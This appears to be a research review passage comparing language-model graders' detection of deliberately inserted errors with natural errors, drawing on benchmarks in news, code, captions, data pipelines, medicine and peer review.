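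*Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 12,013 news items in English, Russian and Kazakh, as text and as synthesised speech. People wrote the genuine items, while language models produced the flawed ones by rewriting articles to include false or misleading details. A detector trained on these items could therefore do well by learning to recognise machine-written text.

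To check for this, the team asked Gemini to rewrite 290 true Russian articles without adding anything false. They also collected 290 false stories that professional fact-checkers had exposed. The table shows the share of each kind of text that two trained detectors flagged as false.

| Text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True article by a person | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True article rewritten by a model | 100% | 58.6% |
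| False story by a person | 100% | 96.2% |
| False article rewritten by a model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT's detection rate on false rewrites is 63 percentage points above its false alarm rate when the original articles are the controls, but 1 point below it when the true rewrites are. For mDeBERTa, the difference falls from 67 points to 31, so that detector had learned something about the content as well as the style. Gemini may have made mistakes in some of the 290 true rewrites, but it is unlikely to have made them in all. Both detectors separated true stories from false ones when people had written them, but the true and false stories came from different sources and differed in tone, so the detectors may have used those clues too.

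The effect should usually be smaller for a rubric grader that has never seen the suite's labels, because it hasn't been able to learn what inserted errors look like. It can still be biased against a certain style. A developer who adjusts the grader's instructions until it does well on the suite can also end up rewarding it for detecting the editing.

### Testing for giveaways

The news experiment suggests a check in which the clean controls go through the same rewriting as the flawed variants. The same model gets the same instructions, except that it replaces the chosen passage with a true one of about the same length, and someone confirms that the new passage is true. If the grader flags these controls more often than the unedited answers, it is reacting to the rewriting.

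Passing this check doesn't rule out every giveaway, because the instructions must still differ in whether they ask for something false. When they do, the model may write more vaguely or with more emphasis, and the grader could use that difference in style to pick out the flawed answers.

A developer can look for such traces by training a simple classifier to predict the label from features that should have nothing to do with the error. Kim and colleagues used eight, including the year, the number of authors and the length of the title. Their classifier was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always guessing the more common label. This advantage of 4.6 percentage points was just below the five they had decided to treat as evidence of an exploitable shortcut. With 1,119 entries, 4.6 points is about three standard errors, so these features probably reveal a little about the label.

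A good result here applies only to the features in the classifier, and eight numbers can't capture an odd choice of words. A classifier trained on the whole text could detect one, but it might also learn to recognise the errors themselves, as happened with OpenAI's classifiers for edited code. One way to avoid this is to remove the altered passage and its counterpart in the clean control, then train the classifier on what remains. That would catch side effects elsewhere in the answer but not a giveaway inside the passage.

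Wording can be a strong clue to whether an answer is false. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored answers by a simple measure of the words they shared with a reference answer. On HaluEval, a set of questions with false answers written by ChatGPT, this measure separated true from false answers with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is partly because correct answers naturally resemble the reference. But on two sets of answers that models had written freely, the measure did no better than guessing. A grader's high score on HaluEval may therefore be due in large part to wording.

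The developer can also look for clues by hiding the question. In the earlier example of a tenant who wants to sublet, no one can tell whether the answer is right without reading the lease. The developer gives a strong model the flawed variant and its clean control, without the lease or the question, and asks which contains the error. Over 200 pairs, a model that was guessing would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time. A much better result means the answers themselves contain a clue.

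Common practice can also provide a clue. Most leases require the landlord's consent to sublet, so a model might pick the answer that departs from this norm. The developer can make the item fairer by including some unusual leases for which the surprising answer is correct. The check also works only when the error depends on the hidden material. Someone who knows physics doesn't need to see the question about pasta to reject the claim that a stronger flame makes boiling water hotter. Even if the model does no better than guessing, it may have missed a clue that the grader would notice.

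Kim and colleagues similarly removed one field of the citation at a time. Removing titles raised the false alarm rate by as much as 35.5 percentage points, so the tools had been relying on the titles, as they should.

### Comparing different ways of making the errors

A grader that has learned one model's habits should do worse on errors inserted by another. A developer can check for this by having a second model insert the same types of error into the same answers. Lin and colleagues included a test with a second generator. Similar detection rates would suggest that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but both models could still leave the same giveaway, since language models share many habits.

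A difference in detection rates can be hard to interpret. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 detected 66% of the fake citations that language models had written and 85% of those that a program had made by changing real ones. The program may have left traces that made its fakes easier to recognise, but the two groups also contained different types of error. The program's fakes included some very easy ones, such as citations with authors called John Doe, whereas the models had mostly invented whole papers or plausible titles. GPT-5.1 had also produced most of the language models' fakes. Recognising its own work as fake should have raised its detection rate on these. It might instead have found its own inventions especially convincing, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on that group.

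Constructed items are also hard to compare with real ones, because there are often too few real ones. Kim and colleagues compared real and constructed fakes of nine types by title length, number of authors and year. They found no significant difference for six types, but had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each. With 10 real examples and 40 constructed ones, their statistical test would detect only a very large difference. For example, if 70% of the real titles were under 60 characters, the test would detect a difference only if fewer than about 22% of the constructed ones were. Kim and colleagues say that their result isn't evidence that the two groups are alike.

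However, 79% of the real fake citations had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of those made by editing. None of the classifier's eight features measured the number of wrong fields, so a suite can pass a test for surface giveaways and still contain errors quite unlike those that models make.

### Asking experts who don't know the label

Because people are poor judges of errors they wrote themselves, other experts should review the items without seeing the labels. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), annotators judged 150 comments that automated tools had made about code changes. They saw the code but not the automated judge's verdicts, and found that 91 of the comments (60.7%) identified a real problem. Researchers graded 180 of the bug reports in *PROBE* without seeing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 reports that neither side found inconclusive.

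For a validation suite, the experts should receive flawed variants, rewritten controls and unedited answers in random order, without knowing how many of each there are. They mark and explain any errors they find, and say whether the answer looks edited. Afterwards, the developer shows them the intended errors they didn't mark and asks whether they agree that these are errors. This step is necessary because an expert who finds nothing wrong may have missed a subtle error or correctly judged a change to be harmless. Knowing the intended answer can sway experts, so they should have to support their agreement with a source or a calculation.

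The suite is much more trustworthy if the experts accept the labels and can't tell which answers were edited. They could still share a mistaken belief or overlook an error in a clean control. Because they read one answer at a time, they would also miss a faint pattern spread over hundreds of answers, such as a slight preference for certain words, that a trained model could detect.

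## Whether inserted errors are easier to detect than natural ones

A suite can pass all of those checks and still contain errors that are easier to detect than the ones the policy makes, which would make the grader's detection rate too high. Testing the same graders on both inserted and natural errors would check this directly, but few studies have done it well. OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder to catch than its natural ones, but the natural ones were all bugs that people had already caught. *HALLMARK* has only a few naturally occurring fake citations, and *OptArgus* uses different measures for its natural and inserted errors.

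### Twelve models reviewing hardware code

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models a specification and a piece of code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Mahmud asked them to judge whether the code was correct or buggy without running it, which is close to what a rubric grader does. For 42 circuit designs, there were three versions of the code: a correct one, a failed attempt by a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and the correct one with one small mechanical change, such as a swapped operator. Simulation confirmed that both flawed versions failed.

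Together, the twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). Ten of the twelve missed more natural than inserted bugs. The models rejected the correct code about equally often in both tests (22.0% and 20.6%), so they weren't simply stricter in one test than in the other.

The detection rates are close, at 94.4% and 98.2%, but the corresponding miss rates are 5.6% and 1.8%. A developer who used the inserted bugs to estimate how many natural ones go undetected would therefore be wrong by a factor of about three. This matters in training because missed errors earn undeserved rewards.

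The evidence is weaker than 504 verdicts would suggest, because they cover only 42 bugs of each kind. A few very hard natural bugs that fooled several models could explain much of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounted for nine of the 28 misses on natural bugs. Without it, the models missed natural bugs 19 times and inserted bugs 5 times. The miss rate also depended on the type of edit. In a slightly larger set of inserted bugs, the models missed none of those that swapped logical operators but 5.0% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, about the same as the rate for natural bugs.

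Mislabelled natural bugs could have made the gap between natural and inserted bugs look much larger, and accounted for most of it. The benchmark originally had 120 pairs of correct and buggy code, but in six of them the "buggy" version did the same thing as the correct one and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. All six came from the natural failures, and though they were only 5% of the pairs, they accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs. Mahmud removed them before comparing natural and inserted bugs.

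### Mistakes in long image captions

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger gap. Its natural errors came from captions of about 200 words that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for 1,000 images, including screenshots, charts and film stills. Professional annotators corrected the factual mistakes, keeping the original wording where they could, and a program compared the two versions to find the wrong words.

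Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors by changing facts in the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2 then tried to spot the changes. Neither model saw the images. The team removed the changes GPT-5.2 found, told Gemini what had made them detectable, and repeated the process.

Fourteen models then received each image with its caption and had to copy out the caption, marking the wrong words. The study scored them by F1, which combines precision ($P$), the share of marked words that are wrong, and recall ($R$), the share of wrong words that the model marked.

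$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A model that marked every word as an error would have perfect recall but a very low F1, because most words in a caption are right.

Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.64 on the inserted errors and 0.10 on the natural ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. These figures probably overstate how much easier the inserted errors are to detect, because F1 falls when errors are rarer, even if the detector is just as good. For example, a detector that marks 60% of wrong words and 2% of right ones would score about 0.61 on a 200-word caption with ten wrong words, but about 0.34 if only two were wrong, because false alarms would then outnumber correct detections.

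The annotators found only 1,724 natural errors in the 1,000 captions, and 37% of the captions had none. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they scored the captions without errors. If each counted as zero, no model could have scored above 0.63 on the natural set. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.10 would then correspond to about 0.16 on the captions with errors, which is still only a quarter of its score on inserted errors.

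Recall for each type of error is a fairer comparison because it depends much less on how common errors are. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's recall on each type.

| Type of error | Natural | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text | 40% | 88% |
| Material | 17% | 66% |
| Kind of object | 13% | 61% |
| Shape | 13% | 57% |
| Number | 12% | 55% |
| Colour | 10% | 72% |
| Position | 9% | 63% |

The gap appears in every row, so a different mix of error types can't be the main cause. Labelling may explain part of it. An annotator who corrects a natural error may have to rephrase a clause, whereas an insertion may change only a word or two. A model that detected a natural error could therefore score lower for flagging too few words. Annotators may also have missed some natural errors, but those would have stayed in the corrected captions and so affected both sets.

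Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, with scores of 0.07 on natural errors and 0.09 on inserted ones. It may have had trouble with copying and marking, in which case its scores are weak evidence of how detectable either kind of error is.

### Faults in data pipelines

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) found the opposite pattern for some models. In its tests, an AI agent has to name the component of a data system that caused an error, such as a daily revenue figure of $124 million that should be $127 million. A program inserted most of the faults into working systems. The natural errors were mistakes that database users had made in their own queries, and each query was turned into a report inside an otherwise sound system. For example, one user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four.

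The first three models in the table were tested on 43 inserted faults and ten natural ones, twice each. The last three were tested later on 40 natural faults and a different set of inserted ones.

| Model | Inserted faults located | Natural faults located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
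| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

Ten faults are too few to rely on. GPT-5's 70% is 14 successes in 20 attempts, two at each fault. If both attempts at a fault always had the same result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which includes its 43% on inserted faults.

The two sets also involve different tasks. The natural faults were all in the report itself, and the agents always read the user's request, which stated what the report should have shown. The inserted faults were often several steps away from the visible symptom, and the agents almost never opened the incident reports that might have helped. Kwok and colleagues found no overlap between the types of fault in the two sets.

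The larger natural set doesn't settle whether inserted errors are easier to detect, because one model did much better on natural faults and two did much worse. Scores of 97%, 5% and 0% on nearly the same cases suggest that something about the set-up, such as whether a model treats the report itself as a possible source of the fault, matters more than how subtle each fault is. The natural faults are also human mistakes, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about errors that models make.

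Both *DetailVerifyBench* and *DataTrace* measure whether a model can locate an error. A rubric grader often only has to reject the answer or withhold a point, which is easier. Qiu and colleagues found that models could often tell that a passage contained an error without being able to point to it. The gap between inserted and natural errors could therefore be smaller for rejection than it was in the captions study. It was smaller in the hardware study, which measured rejection.

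### Partial comparisons in medicine and programming

Some studies cover only one side of the comparison but help to explain it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges that compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation, using pairs of notes that differed in one inserted error. The eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%.

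In three published audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. Errors in a test suite that contains only substitutions would therefore be much easier to detect than natural ones, however realistic each substitution was.

Even when a test suite includes omissions, they can be unrealistic. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they considered removing appeared more than once in the note. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 56% of the attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Even their best methods failed on omissions in which the fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Natural omissions may well be of this kind, but someone who inserts omissions will tend to choose facts that are easy to remove cleanly.

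*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted into reports and on errors that experts had marked in other reports. The judges found most of the inserted false findings, but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. On the expert-marked reports, most judges reported too many errors when there were fewer than six and too few when there were more. Because the two sets of reports were different, these results don't show which kind of error was harder to detect. GPT-4.1 showed no particular advantage or disadvantage in detecting errors it had inserted itself.

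*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) used language models to add bugs to programs that already contained human ones. In a small test on 135 programs, a model repaired programs with only one kind of bug more often than programs with both. The test measured repair rather than detection, and the team checked only that the altered programs were valid code, so some of the changes may have been harmless. The team would have preferred natural model errors but thought it infeasible to collect enough, partly because there is little record of which code a model wrote.

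Even a large collection of natural outputs is of limited use without labels. Ghafouri ran a rule-based checker on 587 unmodified clinical runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. The checker flagged nine, and in each the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. Because Ghafouri counted only the flagged runs, the checker's detection rate on natural faults is unknown and can't be compared with its 71% on inserted ones.

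### Why natural errors might be harder

Inserted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones because they clash with the text around them. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, put errors into English translations of Sinhala sentences and trained a model to detect them. When given the Sinhala original, the model assigned a flawed sentence a higher risk score than a sound one about 97% of the time. A version given no Sinhala at all did so about 85% of the time. Many of the errors must therefore have been noticeable from the English alone, perhaps because a substituted antonym sounded odd in context.

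The captions study provides a rough estimate of how much such clues matter. GPT-5.2 scored 0.63 on the inserted errors before filtering and 0.43 after two rounds of removing errors that it could spot without the image. A third round made no difference. The score of Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not used in the filtering, fell from 0.57 to 0.39. GPT-5.2 scored 0.05 on natural errors, so clues in the text explained only some of the difference between inserted and natural errors.

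Inserted errors can be hard to tell from natural ones. In *Wronging a Right* (2018), a person tried to pick out the machine-made grammatical errors in three sets of sentences, each with 50 machine-made errors and 50 genuine ones, and identified between 14% and 28% of them. Making an error fit into a long answer is probably harder, because many other sentences have to agree with it.

A second explanation is that a natural error often follows from the answer's own reasoning. Suppose a policy has wrongly learned that a tenant can sublet a flat without asking the landlord. Its answer might state that a lease gives the tenant full control of the property, conclude that no consent is needed, and advise the tenant to advertise at once. A grader that checks whether each step supports the next would find nothing wrong. Someone who inserts the same error into a sound answer might change the conclusion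 and the advice but give little reasoning for them. Taşaltı and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their two larger judges accepted more wrong answers when the working agreed with the answer.

The third reason may matter most for rubric graders. An inserted error usually replaces something the model got right, which a similar model can probably check. A natural error occurs where the model failed, and the grader may also fail there. One natural error in *DetailVerifyBench* was a claim that the Safari icon appeared in the row of icons on a Mac screen. Most of the models missed the mistake because the icon is usually there and the picture is tiny. The errors inserted by Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, mostly altered details that Gemini 3 Pro had described correctly.

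Software testing has a close parallel. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) examined fuzzers, which look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. The fuzzers found inserted bugs significantly faster than natural ones, partly because the insertion tool put bugs on paths through the program that it could already reach.

How people collect natural errors can bias the comparison in either direction. A set limited to errors that someone noticed makes natural errors seem easier to detect than they are, as in OpenAI's study, while correct answers mislabeled as wrong make them seem harder, as they did at first in Mahmud's.

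Finally, the two sets may contain different types of error. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of type $k$ among the inserted and natural errors, and let $d_k$ and $d'_k$ be the grader's detection rates on them. The difference between the overall rates then has two parts:

$$D_{\text{ins}} - D_{\text{nat}} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,d_k + \sum_k q_k\,(d_k - d'_k)$$

Reweighting removes the part of the gap that comes from the mix of error types, but not the part that comes from natural errors being harder to detect than inserted ones of the same type. In the earlier example, the grader detected 82% of the errors in the suite, or 63% after reweighting. Suppose it detects 90% of the policy's own wrong figures, 55% of its omitted conditions and 30% of its unsupported inferences, all lower than in the suite. Its true detection rate is then 52%. Of the 30-point gap between 82% and 52%, 19 points come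 from the mix of types and 11 from natural errors being harder to detect.

The captions study suggests that the second part can be large. Closely matching the error types doesn't guarantee success in other uses either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the inserted arithmetic errors included nearly all the mistakes the models made on their own, but training on them didn't teach the models to correct themselves.

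Error types can also be too broad for a fair comparison. "Wrong number" covers both a miscounted crowd and a dog with five legs. Errors of the same type can differ in severity as well.

### An experiment that could separate these explanations

A developer could take a random sample of the policy's answers and have two experts read every one, without seeing any grader's verdict, and record the type and severity of each error. For each flawed answer, the developer would find a sound answer by the same policy to the same question and prepare three flawed versions of it.

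| Version | False claim | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | The policy's own | The policy's own flawed answer |
| B | The same claim as in A | A sound answer to the same question |
| C | A new claim of the same type and severity | The same sound answer as in B |

If graders detect B more often than A, the reasoning around a natural error helps hide it. If they detect C more often than B, the policy tends to make errors on points that graders also find difficult. If they detect all three equally often, the gaps in other studies probably come from the mix of errors, the labels or how people collected them.

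Each version needs a clean control. For A, the control is the same answer after an expert has corrected the error. For B and C, it is the sound answer, rewritten the same way as the flawed versions. Other experts should confirm the type and severity of each error without knowing which version they are reading. They should not match the errors for subtlety, because the experiment measures subtlety. Every grader should judge each version separately, with the same rubric and instructions.

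The experiment needs a fair number of questions. Let $b$ be the share of questions on which a grader detects only the error in B, and $c$ the share on which it detects only the one in A. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

With $b$ at 20% and $c$ at 10%, this gives about 230. If one answer in five is flawed, each expert would have to read about 1,150 answers to find 230 flawed ones, which would take 230 hours at 12 minutes per answer.

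Mahmud's study comes closest to this design. It used the same circuits, correct code and reviewers for both kinds of bug, but didn't match the bugs by type or severity. It also had no equivalent of version B, so it can't show why the natural bugs were harder to detect.

A matched experiment can also find no gap in detection rates even when a suite is too easy. If natural errors are harder to detect only because more of them are omissions, matching by type will hide the difference. The developer should therefore also compare the suite's overall detection rate with the rate on the whole random sample.

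### Ranking graders and predicting their miss rates

Inserted errors could rank graders correctly even if they greatly understate how much each grader misses. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between models' F1 scores on inserted errors and on natural ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They concluded that inserted errors can be used to compare models.

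But some of those models could barely do the task, which makes them easy to rank below the rest. Among the six that scored highest on inserted errors, the correlation is only about 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on inserted errors and Qwen3.5-397B on natural ones. Developers usually choose between strong graders, so the lower correlation is more relevant to them, though six models are too few to measure it well.

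The results for hardware code are similar. The twelve models rank in almost the same order by overall accuracy on natural and inserted bugs, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But half of each accuracy score comes from judging the same correct code, and when the models are ranked only by how many bugs they missed, the correlation falls to about 0.2. OpenAI's o4-mini missed three natural bugs and no inserted ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no natural bugs and one inserted one. With so few misses, most of these differences could be chance. Llama 3.3 70B was the worst at catching both kinds of bug.

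In *DataTrace*, each group of three models ranked in the same order on natural faults as on inserted ones. For any one group, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The order of error types by difficulty may also differ between inserted and natural errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, colour errors were the second-easiest to detect of the seven types in the table when they were inserted, and the second-hardest when they were natural. A developer who used the inserted errors to look for the grader's weaknesses would have concluded that it was good at detecting colour errors.

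How much this matters depends on what the suite is for. A developer choosing between two graders, or between two sets of instructions for one grader, only needs to rank them correctly. Inserted errors can be good enough for this when the difference in performance is large, provided that neither grader has learned to recognise the editing. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's detector, for instance, easily beat two other measures on inserted errors, but it had been trained on errors from the same process and the other two had not.

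A developer needs a grader's actual miss rate to decide whether the grader is good enough to supply rewards, how many of its verdicts people should check, and where to set a pass mark. When Fox and colleagues moved from their constructed notes to real ones from commercial products, none of their score thresholds carried over.

Software engineers have long tried to use inserted errors to estimate how many natural errors a program contains. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes a method that Mills developed in 1972. One person adds known errors to a program and another looks for errors of any kind. As with the two experts' lists earlier, the share of known errors that the second person finds gives an estimate of the share of natural errors found. A reviewer who finds 40 of 50 added errors and 20 natural ones would estimate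 that there are 25 natural errors, so five remain. But if natural errors are harder to find and the reviewer has found only half of them, there are actually 40, and 20 remain. According to the spreadsheet study, the method has worked for estimating how many easy errors remain but has failed for hard ones.

A developer who needs the miss rate should therefore measure it on a random sample of the policy's own errors. Even 100 flawed answers to different questions would help. If the grader detected 70 of them, its true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 79%. That range is too wide to compare two similar graders, but it is enough to show that a 95% detection rate on inserted errors is far too optimistic.

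## Whether training on inserted errors carries over to natural ones

Training experiments offer another way to compare inserted and natural errors. If a model learns to catch inserted errors but misses natural ones, the two kinds must differ in some way that affects the model, even if people can't see it. If the training also helps with natural errors, the two kinds share something a model can learn. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained mostly on inserted bugs, also got better at finding natural bugs, though it improved less on those. In later experiments, carryover to natural errors ranged from almost complete failure to apparent success.

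### Small models trained to correct themselves

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley report the failure in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to teach models to correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning, using a method from self-driving cars. A car trained only on good driving doesn't learn what to do when it drifts towards the edge of its lane, so engineers shift the camera's position in the training data and teach the car to steer back.

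The researchers used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. The models worked one step at a time. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step followed each wrong step. The researchers trained the models to predict the announcement and the correction, but left the wrong step out of the training target so that the models wouldn't learn to write it.

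The researchers studied the multiplication mistakes that models made after training only on correct solutions, then wrote rules to imitate them. The rules added or dropped a carry, changed one or two digits, or added a small random number to the result. In Sudoku, half the inserted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that could still have taken more than one number.

For the test, the researchers cut off each solution just after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as noticed if the model wrote in the next line that there was a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was right. A program had inserted some of the errors. The rest were natural errors made by a second model, which had the same starting point as the first but had trained only on correct solutions.

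| Model and task | Result | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Noticed | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The training also did little to improve the models' final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma 3.

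The researchers did not measure the false alarm rate, or how often the models announced a mistake after a correct step. But they tested each model on both inserted and natural errors, so a general tendency to announce mistakes can't explain the drop.

### How the same wrong line can be easier or harder to catch

To test whether this happened because the inserted errors differed from the models' natural ones, the researchers took 100 multiplication solutions with natural errors from each model and ran the inserting program 10,000 times on the step that had gone wrong. The program reproduced the exact wrong line at least once for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 96.0% of Llama 3.2's and 99.0% of Gemma 3's.

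The Berkeley researchers concluded that natural errors depend on their context in a way that inserted errors don't. Suppose two solutions both contain the line "7 × 8 = 54". In the first, a program picked a line at random and changed 56 to 54. The model would have written 56 there, so it can catch the error by comparing the line with its own prediction. In the second, the model wrote the 54 itself, because the line before is "6 × 9 = 54" and it tends to repeat a number it has just written. It would predict 54 again, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

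Nearly all the errors in training are of the first kind, so a model can do very well by checking for lines it would not have written. This method does not work on errors of the second kind. The coverage test does not distinguish the two kinds, because a program that sometimes changes 56 to 54 can reproduce both.

The researchers did not establish what the models had learned, but one result is consistent with this account. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the same wrong line 25% of the time, sometimes straight after announcing a mistake. The car analogy also does not hold here, because a car near the edge of its lane has to steer back however it got there, whereas a model that has made a natural error still has the tendency that caused it.

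The mix of errors may explain part of the drop, though. An error counts as covered even if the program produces it only once in 10,000 attempts. By a stricter measure, the program had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact wrong line for about 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, but for only about 30% of Gemma 3's. Qwen2.5 also had a much smaller drop on multiplication, but this could be a coincidence, since there are only two models to compare and Qwen2.5 was far better at multiplication anyway. The researchers reported no coverage test for Sudoku, where Qwen2.5 went from detecting almost every error to detecting almost none.

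The design does rule out two of the other reasons why inserted errors might be easier to detect. Each solution stopped at its first error, so no later text could contradict an inserted error and no earlier faulty reasoning could support a natural one. This leaves the third reason, that natural errors occur at points where a similar model also fails.

The researchers tested two more explanations. Checking a multiplication step takes about as much work as doing it, so the models might have been unable to check. The researchers therefore added Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one, but the models missed most natural errors there too. They also tried adding randomness to the models' output, which made little difference to how many errors the models corrected.

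They also tried having a language model write more realistic errors, but it often pointed out the mistake in the text or made one that nobody would make. Other builders of such pipelines have found the same.

### Whether models overlook errors in their own text

Language models might also be bad at correcting anything that appears as their own words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If $a_{\text{user}}$ and $a_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, the "blind spot" is

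$$B = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}$$

Across 14 models that answer without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

This is a large effect, but it can't account for the Berkeley result, because both the inserted and the natural errors there appeared in text that the model was continuing as its own. In Tsui's test on natural errors, changing who appeared to have made the error helped with only a small share. When a user's message contained mistakes that the models themselves had made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui notes that it isn't clear whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or just failed to use it.

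Tsui shrank the blind spot by 76% by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, which often correct themselves as they work. The reasoning models were correcting their own mistakes, while two of the three test sets contained inserted errors, so in this case learning did carry over from natural errors to inserted ones. The trained model still wasn't good at the task. On the test set of genuine model errors, it reached the right answer in 23% of cases when the error was in its own reply and 30% when it was in the user's message.

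Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Graders are always instructed to look for faults, whereas nothing in particular prompts a model to stop and check while continuing its own solution. This is one reason to expect graders to do better on natural errors than the Berkeley models did.

### A detector for errors in peer reviews

The most encouraging result comes from *HalluPeer*, for which Lin and colleagues altered reviews of conference papers so that they made false claims about the papers. They trained Qwen3-32B on altered reviews from one 2024 conference and tested it on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another. Two experts had compared these reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and had found factual errors in 20 of them.

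| Detector | Genuine errors found | False alarms on 1,141 sound reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 (22.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B, no such training | 19 of 20 | 337 (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 of 20 | 264 (23.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no such training | 14 of 20 | 388 (34.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no such training | 20 of 20 | 376 (33.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no such training | 17 of 20 | 3 (0.3%) |

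A perfect score on 20 cases leaves the true detection rate uncertain. A detector with a true detection rate of $d$ catches all 20 with probability $d^{20}$, which is 2.5% when $d$ is 83%, so the 95% interval runs from 83% to 100%. The test also counted whole reviews, so a detector could get credit for flagging a review because of some other, sound sentence. With a false alarm rate of 22.1%, a detector that couldn't recognise genuine errors at all would flag about four of the 20 on average. The 20 are also the errors that two experts noticed, so any subtler ones are among the "sound" reviews.

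Training on inserted errors did carry over to real reviews, but mainly by reducing false alarms. Qwen3-32B found 19 of the 20 errors before training, so its perfect score afterwards owes little to the training. It clearly improved on sound reviews, where it raised 85 fewer false alarms. The smaller model also raised fewer false alarms and may have become slightly better at detecting errors, though two extra errors out of 20 could easily be chance.

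Even the improved false alarm rate is a serious problem when genuine errors are this rare. If a share $\pi$ of the reviews contain an error, and the detection and false alarm rates are $d$ and $f$, the share of flagged reviews that really contain one is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 1.7%, and the result is 20 out of 272, or 7.4%. If half the reviews had contained errors, as in a typical validation suite, about 82% of the same detector's flags would have been correct. If the policy made errors as rarely as these reviewers did, a grader with these rates would wrongly penalise about 13 sound answers for every flawed one it caught.

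Lin and colleagues also ran their detector on 13,803 real reviews and had experts read 200 of the cases it flagged. Only 11 (5.5%) were genuine errors, which is consistent with the 7.4%. Some false alarms arose because reviewers often repeated exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing. By contrast, 17 of the 20 reviews that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged without special training contained a genuine error, though it missed three.

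Qwen3-32B had written all the training errors, so Lin and colleagues also tested the detector on errors that Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B had inserted. With Mistral's errors, the detection rate fell from 85% to 81% on one conference's reviews and from 88% to 84% on the other's. With Llama's errors, it rose slightly for the first conference and stayed the same for the second. The detector had evidently learned to detect more than Qwen's style, though all three models followed the same procedure and list of error types.

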